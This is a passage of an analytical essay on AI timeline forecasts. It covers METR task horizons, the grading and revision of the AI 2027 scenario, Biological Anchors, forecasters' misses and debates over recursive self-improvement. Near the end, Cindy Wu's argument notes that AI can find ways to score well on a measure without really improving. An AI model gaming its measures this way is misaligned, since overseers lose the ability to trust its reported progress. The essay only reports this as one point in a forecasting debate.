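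Part of this gap comes from how METR defines task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the field could finish up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect their own researchers' speed, this difference could account for a factor of ten, leaving a gap of about 3.3 at OpenAI. At a doubling every four months, a factor of 3.3 is about seven months of progress, compared with 20 months for the full factor of 33.

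The benchmark's 80% figures are also in dispute. For a model that Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis of METR's data gave about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. The statistician who works with METR got results about twice as high as METR's for recent models, and suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the expert time estimates as real differences in difficulty. If benchmark figures are wrong by similar factors today, the gap at OpenAI could be a factor of about 4 to 66.

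For a forecast of 2035, it matters more whether the gap is growing. A fixed gap delays each milestone by a fixed number of doublings. But if benchmark task horizons double every four months and real ones every seven, the gap grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% task horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

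OpenAI's results on longer tasks point the other way. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 in seven months. This is equivalent to the task horizon doubling about every 2.7 months if each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third, as it did for Opus 4.5, or about every 4.6 months if each doubling halves them.

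On either assumption, AI at OpenAI was improving at tasks of a few hours about as fast as METR's recent trend, even if its most reliable performance was improving more slowly. These figures cover less than a year at one company, and they depend on which tasks researchers chose to give it. If researchers gave AI harder work as it improved, the success rates understate its progress.

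## AI 2027: grading a scenario and revising its dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates all its coding in early 2027. By the end of that year, it builds superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. METR's task horizons were a main input to the scenario's dates.

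AI 2027 contains many numbers that anyone could check within months. It predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the leading company would be worth $500 billion. During 2026 that company's yearly revenue would reach $55 billion and its value $2.5 trillion. By the end of 2026, AI would be making AI software research 1.9 times as fast.

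The scenario's timeline was faster than its main authors expected. Lifland told AXRP that it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They began in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, according to the AI Futures Project. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, they were December 2030 and January 2035, more than three and seven years later than in the scenario.

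### Titotal's critique of the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates. The simpler version of that model projected METR's 80% task horizon, then about 15 minutes, forward until it reached the length the forecasters thought a "superhuman coder" would need. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The model also allowed for AI speeding up research.

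Much of the dispute was about the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave 45% weight to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

With their median of 4.5 months for *T*, the task horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even before counting any help from AI. Titotal objected that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

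*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that anyone who changes the starting horizon should change the doubling time too. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI would also have a much longer doubling time, and the whole curve would shift later. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date is still very sensitive to the 10%. At 8%, the median the authors chose for their next model, the same sum is 12.5*T*, or about 56 months.

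They also defended the curve itself, arguing that because task length is measured in human time, an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They conceded that their original reasoning was underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45%. Titotal had shown that several curves fit the past data about equally well and then diverge enormously. They agreed, so the choice of curve rests mostly on the conceptual argument. That argument is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but it is weak evidence about whether that happens in 2027 or 2037.

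Titotal also found a mistake in how the model estimated AI's effect on research speed. Lifland's median estimates were that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to use the geometric mean of only the gains above normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5. That mean is 0.87, which gives a halfway speed of 1.87 times normal. When extended to earlier years, the faulty code also gave multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI had slowed research down.

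Fixing this moved the median date by about nine months. After the authors addressed every problem raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small fixes of their own, the simpler version's median date for a superhuman coder had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500 and described such corrections as normal in a young field.

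The forecast date slipped 27 months mostly because two people checked the work and found errors. A reader of the original model should have allowed for such errors, as Lifland did. His personal median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

### The February 2026 grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the first nine months of its own scenario with what happened. It expressed the result as a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the predicted speed. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's value would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, so a rise predicted to take about two months took about six, a pace multiplier of roughly a third.

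Their headline figure was 65%. They averaged the predictions within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the details. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The mean and median are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

The authors preferred the categories because most of their uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of computing produces, and capability can be tracked directly. The categories also make statistical sense because the seven computing predictions aren't independent. But nobody had fixed the method in April 2025, so a critic or a supporter could defend a figure anywhere from 58% to 84%.

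The individual results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, when the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%. Even at the end of the year the best score was only 81%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey had expected 88% by then.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. The authors' best guess was that no company had run one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025, though they were very unsure.
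- AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind.

The last result partly reflects an error about the starting point. The authors had come to think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the beginning. Research may have been speeding up nearly as fast as predicted, but from a lower base, like output in the made-up industry whose statisticians overestimated its starting level.

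They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, coding agents spread quickly, while agents for everyday errands attracted few users. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the authors estimated the real lead among top US companies at zero to two months. Some of the successful predictions were easy. For example, the passage on how companies train an AI to follow a written specification was already true at publication.

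The grade for the task horizon depends on which curve is used as the benchmark. Against the project's published curve, METR's 80% task horizon was growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace, but that curve contained an error and didn't represent the model's output. When the authors instead used a typical simulation from among those in which the model produces a superhuman coder in March 2027, the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

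Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the fair grade for the public forecast. The 1.04 grade is a better test of the underlying model, but still a weak one, because simulations that reach the milestone years later may have looked much the same in 2025.

The curves separate more in 2026. At the end of that year, a typical simulation from the old model that matches the scenario's dates has an 80% task horizon of about three working weeks. In the project's newer model, a path drawn to match the same dates has a horizon of about a year, roughly 17 times as long. If the actual horizon were three working weeks at that point, AI would be on schedule by the old model and about four doublings behind by the newer one.

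A pace of 65% is also faster than Lifland had expected. Lifland's median forecast put a superhuman coder in mid-2030, rather than early 2027 as in the scenario, which implies an average pace from April 2025 of a little over a third of the scenario's. This comparison is rough because Lifland's forecast didn't require a constant pace, but it shows how a scenario can miss most of its targets while events still move faster than its author's median forecast.

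### The August regrading

By August 2026 the grade had improved. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that real events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and used about 75% as a single figure.

These results aren't directly comparable with February's. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 computing predictions, most of which had been hits. They left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they lacked data. They also graded AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models, instead of using one estimate for both as before.

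If the two grades measure the same thing, progress must have sped up by more than the change from 65% to 75% suggests, because each figure is an average from April 2025 onwards. Nine months at 65% covers just under six months of the scenario, and 15 months at 75% covers just over 11. Progress in the last six of those 15 months would therefore have been about 90% of the scenario's pace.

Their largest miss was on public attention to AI, measured by a survey that had shown no increase. This arguably doesn't belong in the average, because AI can improve quickly whether or not the public notices. The scenario also made errors about mid-2026 that no multiplier captures. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects, but the authors saw no sign of this. OpenBrain's security is also good enough to keep out major criminal groups, but the authors didn't think Anthropic or OpenAI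 had achieved that.

### From a pace to a date

Starting from April 2025, the scenario takes 21 months to reach the start of 2027, when coding is about to become fully automated, and 33 months to reach superintelligence at the end of that year. Dividing both by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029, which matches the authors' own range. The table repeats the calculation for the other averages from the February grading.

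| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the first date by 11 months and the second by 17. The calculation also needs three assumptions.

Projecting the 65% pace forward assumes that the lag is a constant factor. By the end of 2025, that pace had left reality about three months behind the scenario. If a temporary disturbance caused the lag, the gap stays at three months and coding is automated around April 2027. If everything takes 50% longer than in the scenario, coding is automated in December 2027. Nine months of data can hardly distinguish between these two cases.

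Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence in three of them that progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Stretching the scenario's timeline by a constant factor is especially doubtful for 2027, when its progress comes largely from AI improving AI. That adjustment would be right only if this feedback were weaker or slower by the same proportion as everything else. If AI helps research less than it does in the scenario, the lag should grow once the scenario's progress starts to depend on that help.

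**The indicators may not track the milestone.** A company can earn $20 billion from people who use a chatbot for letters and recipes without getting closer to automating its engineers. AI's effect on research speed is much more closely tied to the milestone, but it was the worst-measured item in the grading. In a randomised trial by METR, early-2025 tools made experienced open-source programmers slower, while the median member of Anthropic's technical staff later reported being twice as fast at coding. The tools and settings differed, but the METR trial also found that participants overestimated how much AI helped them. According to Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google, AI handles much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. This is another reason to doubt that the milestone will arrive on schedule just because benchmark scores have.

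The authors expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow. Allowing for this moved the path from automated coding to superintelligence from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. But AI labour may compensate for slower growth in human labour. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises METR's review of Anthropic as finding that extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the recent speed-up but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

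In August 2026, the authors added a further condition to their forecasts, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They admitted that they had been unclear about this before and that some of them had already been assuming it. If governments or companies hold AI back, a late milestone won't count against the forecasts.

### Where the revisions came from

In December 2025 the project replaced its model with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model extrapolates task horizons against effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in software efficiency. Compute, human researchers and AI all affect how fast effective compute grows. Later stages cover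 "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and then self-improvement by AI that has fully replaced human researchers.

With Lifland's median settings and the same kind of curve, the old model's forecast for a superhuman coder was January 2027, and the new model's was December 2031. The authors explained the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay in years |
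|---|---|
| Task horizons had grown more slowly than expected | 0.6 |
| Other revised parameters | 0.4 |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated | 2 |
| Slower future growth in computing power and staff | 1 |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 |

Only about an eighth of the delay, 0.6 years, came from something the authors had observed going slower than predicted. Even that part may have been temporary, since the task horizon was slightly ahead of a similar path in the February grading. The largest part came from changing how they modelled AI's help with research. The old model had implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so that doubling research speed would double the rate of progress indefinitely. It also contained the interpolation mistake.

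The authors' own medians moved less than the model's. Lifland's went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to 2032 for an Automated Coder, because his earlier judgment already included much of the correction. Outcomes also influenced the personal forecasts. In July 2025, Lifland partly attributed a delay in his forecast to the METR trial, and in November Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat slower than the scenario.

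The dates then moved earlier, as these medians for the Automated Coder show.

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New results played a much larger part in the April change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised measurements, three new AI models that stayed on the faster trend, and rapid growth in the use of coding agents. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the task horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% task horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

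A rough calculation separates the effects of Kokotajlo's two changes. Getting from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes to three working years takes nearly 14 doublings, so shortening each by a month and a half brings the date forward by about 20 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The actual revision was smaller, about a year and a half, because the model doesn't follow a plain exponential. Perhaps a quarter of it came from lowering the requirement, a change Kokotajlo based on an impression.

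Kokotajlo had said in December that the date should move earlier if task horizons kept growing at their current pace or faster, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. At the time he thought a slowdown was more likely than not. Because he stated the rule before the results came in, he can't fairly be accused of inventing it to fit them. His dates have also moved both earlier and later, so they don't drift predictably, as they would if he only ever pushed them back.

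In August the authors added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. But the current uplift is very uncertain. Starting from 1.2, near the top of a METR study's range, the same calculation gives about May 2029. Starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff, it gives autumn 2027.

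All three methods produced similar dates, which the authors found somewhat reassuring. Readers should be less reassured, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also shared the rest of the model. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but they acknowledged that they may have been biased, and Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output.

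Their ranges remained wide. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Their colleague Brendan Halstead had a median of January 2029 and an 80% interval from January 2027 to January 2050. Lifland's interval had been wider in December, reaching 2085. That fits the AI Futures Project's earlier answer to a reader who asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty. They said it should on average, but a later date might leave them less sure, because slow progress spreads the probability over more distant years.

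### The surprise of November 2026

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic moved the dates again. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. This put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, although research speed had been one of the most delayed items in both gradings. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

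They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously put the 50% point for this milestone at the end of 2028, and Lifland around 2030. The Automated Coder comes before the Superhuman AI Researcher, so its expected date must have become earlier too.

An outcome with less than a 4% chance is a large miss, this time because progress was faster than forecast, and it suggests a problem in one part of the model. The biggest reason the dates moved later in December was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. If METR is right, that estimate was probably lowered too far. The old model's larger speedup may have been closer to the truth, even though part of it came from a bug.

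One of the new methods kept the August model but discarded every simulation that didn't match the 1.7 figure. It gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. But the remaining simulations come from the model's extreme tail, and a match this unlikely is also a reason to doubt the model. The authors looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which depend less on the model's structure, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

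The 1.7 figure is uncertain. The low end of METR's plausible range for the total speed-up was 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be only about 1.2. The speed-up had also begun around October 2025, so part of it was already under way during both gradings. The blogger Zvi similarly complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revising their dates were belatedly reacting to evidence they already had.

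In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI seems closer to automating research than Davidson had thought, and seems to be approaching that point faster. Davidson considers this a strong reason for earlier dates but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to make the next one come sooner, even without more computing power.

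Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while AI 2027 rates it as likely. If those positions mean about 40% and 60%, reaching the end of 2027 without one would favour Zvi's forecast by only 1.5 to 1.

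## AI forecasts that progress overtook

The speed-up at Anthropic surprised the AI 2027 group, but most other forecasters had expected even slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18 months, a pace multiplier between a third and one.

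Some of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. The table compares forecasts for the end of 2026 with what had happened by October. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
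|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% task horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected more progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, but his forecasts were still far too low. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

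These misses are correlated. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, as Cotra did in January 2026. The faster trend continued. One wrong guess about the pace of progress can make forecasts for benchmarks, task horizons and revenue all too low, so together these misses count as little more than one.

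Todd also misread the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If the odds double every three months, a score of 2% rises to 4%, 8%, 14% and 25% in the first year, then to 40%, 57%, 72% and 84% in the second. Someone who expected the first quarter's gain of two points to repeat every quarter would forecast only 18% after two years, which is far too low even though the odds grew at a constant rate.

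The best FrontierMath score rose from roughly 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later, so the odds doubled about five times. It then reached roughly 94% in about nine months, another four and a half doublings.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate on benchmarks. Epoch AI analysed a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Many were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

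| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

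The median forecast was almost exact for two benchmarks, too high for one and too low for two. It missed by the most on Cybench. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated that benchmark's trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish scores that revealed strong hacking skills.

Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, partly because the survey used an outdated baseline. Its $4.7 billion baseline relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated baseline therefore accounts for almost half of the miss, and faster growth than expected accounts for the rest.

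Forecasters could easily overcorrect after a miss like this by assuming that the recent pace will continue. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast as it had in early 2026, it would equal the output of the whole world economy in early 2028.

Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted the next year about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference.

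People can forecast a late date for advanced AI because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they think high scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is. Epoch AI describes the second belief as a crucial difference between Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, who has argued that advanced AI is decades away. A year of benchmark results can test the first belief but provides little evidence about the second.

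### The largest miss was in mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, the median date they gave for AI to solve an open mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million reward.

OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Understanding AI's *An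 Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed on 21 November that every step was valid.

If the researchers thought a solution was equally likely in every year, their median of 2054 implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. On the same assumption, that implies about 6% in the first year. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

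A forecaster who had given success a 50% chance would beat these forecasts by a likelihood ratio of between 7 and 12. That is close to the ratio of 8 that Royall called moderate evidence, and it is much stronger evidence than any single task-horizon reading has provided.

Todd had expected AI to take longer to master FrontierMath, and had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one successful bold forecast isn't much evidence of skill when many people make such forecasts.

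The survey's date for mathematics is hard to reconcile with its other results. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median date of 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2054 for solving a famous open mathematics problem. The median date for automating every occupation was 2098. Machines could surpass every mathematician and still fail to solve a particular problem, but a twelve-year gap is odd and suggests that many respondents didn't check their own answers for consistency.

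The sample may also have been skewed towards forecasts of slower progress. Only about 10% of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and the survey probably included too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew from. Even so, the forecast date for machines surpassing people at every task was five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

### Biological Anchors: sound premises and a late date

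A long-horizon forecast can also predict a date that is much too late even when most of the reasoning behind it is right. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Biological Anchors, a report estimating when companies would have enough computing power to train AGI. Scott Alexander reviewed its record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using a weighted average of five guesses. One guess was based on the assumption that an AI as capable as a person would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. Cotra then estimated how fast effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would grow, and forecast that AGI would arrive when it reached the required level. The median date was about 2053.

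Alexander thinks the most doubtful premises of Cotra's forecast held up well. More computation drove most of the improvement in AI after 2020. Cotra also came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but did not account for companies training each model for longer.

The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's later data show efficiency rising 200% a year, or tripling. Physical training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, so effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.

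An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as is available today, and physical compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year. Reaching that level takes about 18 years if algorithmic efficiency improves by 30% a year, but less than 12 if it triples every year.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved about every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. Cotra thought progress towards AGI would be slower, because researchers could optimise directly for a simple image test but not for an AI that nobody had yet built.

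Cotra's adjustment to the paper's rate was in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten cites later research showing that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. AlexNet's task was easy, so researchers had already found many of the possible gains, while the hardest tasks still had much room for improvement. The adjustment accounts for about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the rest would have remained without it.

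Cotra had warned readers that her model's assumption about algorithmic progress had the least research behind it, and she expected many of them to change it. It was therefore the obvious assumption to check when AI improved faster than the model implied. Because the report listed its inputs separately, others could replace the bad one without discarding the rest, which would have been much harder if the report had given only a date.

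Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander thought this effect had barely begun by February 2026, so it couldn't explain why progress had already outpaced the original model.

The 2050s date could still be right, since AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander calls it implausible because the corrected inputs imply an earlier date and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But nobody has been able to test the estimate of how much computation AGI needs. If the true requirement is far larger than estimated, that error could offset the one in algorithmic progress and make the original date right by luck.

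### Cotra's next forecast

Cotra brought the Biological Anchors median forward to 2040 in 2022, but underestimated progress again in 2026. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour task horizon by the end of the year. After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the January forecast already seemed much too conservative.

That reading was too imprecise to settle the matter, so Cotra also looked at individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents given very precise specifications had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

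The year also had ten months left. Starting from 12 hours, the task horizon would reach 32 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, and 68 hours if it doubled every four. Cotra's new guess of more than 100 hours required a doubling about every three and a quarter months. But starting from 5 hours, the low end of METR's interval, doubling every four months would give only about 30 hours, well inside the January forecast's range of 15 to 40. The case for revising the forecast therefore depended on the other evidence too.

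Cotra had another reason to expect faster growth: people can divide long projects more easily than short ones. Several programmers can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but they can split a month-long project into parts. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might handle much larger projects. Cotra expected this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project well enough might take two months.

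Cotra's forecast for AI research changed much less. In January, Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without any people by the end of the year. Other forecasters thought this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it again seemed about right to Cotra. Automating research would also take judgment and creativity, which still seemed to be weaknesses of AI. But Cotra no longer saw any solid trend that could rule out full automation soon.

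The January forecast may look better than it deserves to. If METR publishes no figure above Claude Mythos's 16 hours by the end of December, Cotra's median will count as too high under literal scoring, when the real problem was that METR had run out of sufficiently hard tasks. Planned Obsolescence had anticipated that METR might struggle to measure such long task horizons.

### From mathematics to everything else

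The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed a long-run forecast much more. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel published this a week before the Riemann proof, so the change rested on earlier results, including the Navier-Stokes solution.

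Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics can't yet work as Patel's video editor. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can check many of its results, for example by testing whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text it hasn't seen. AI that excels at such research could improve AI in general.

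That last step has precedents. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, for translation, but it also worked well for generating text and images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the methods proved useful in other fields.

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that AI was beginning to automate proof but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want training methods that work. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so a proof without new ideas may be of limited value to them.

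The Riemann proof may help test Ord's objection. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Mathematicians are still studying the proof to find out what ideas it contains. Deep new theory would weaken Ord's objection, but if the proof turns out to be an enormous combination of known methods, both the objection and Patel's reply would stand.

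Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the effort lies in defining a good measure of progress, because AI can find ways to score well without really improving. Patel answered that some measures capture general ability, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel added that recent gains from training data came mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. The answer about data is good, but the one about measurement is weaker, since even a broad test can stop being informative once developers train AI to do well on it.

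Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, still gives a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Erdil and Kokotajlo together on 27 November. They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of outside data. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo at above 50%.

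Success in mathematics is only indirect evidence about this, because testing a new training method may take far more computing power than checking a proof by computer. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Garicano and Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each further unit of progress took more resources. They concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam, another sceptic, had argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's report on Anthropic made that claim much harder to defend.

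Wiblin, whose position is between Patel's and Erdil's, thinks the amount of feedback available in a field is perhaps the best predictor of how fast AI will improve there. Faster progress than forecast in mathematics should therefore raise expectations much more for coding and other work that a computer can check than for running a café or shop, where AI managers have struggled with staff, suppliers and paperwork.

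How far a broader AI forecast should move depends on more than how surprising the mathematical results were. Suppose a reader gave superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance before those results. Multiplying the odds by 7, the lowest ratio calculated above, would raise that chance to 64%. But that ratio compares forecasts of fast and slow progress in mathematics. Someone who expected AI to advance quickly only where answers are easy to check would have expected these results nearly as much as someone who expected rapid progress everywhere. If the results were only twice as likely under rapid progress everywhere, the chance should rise to 33%.

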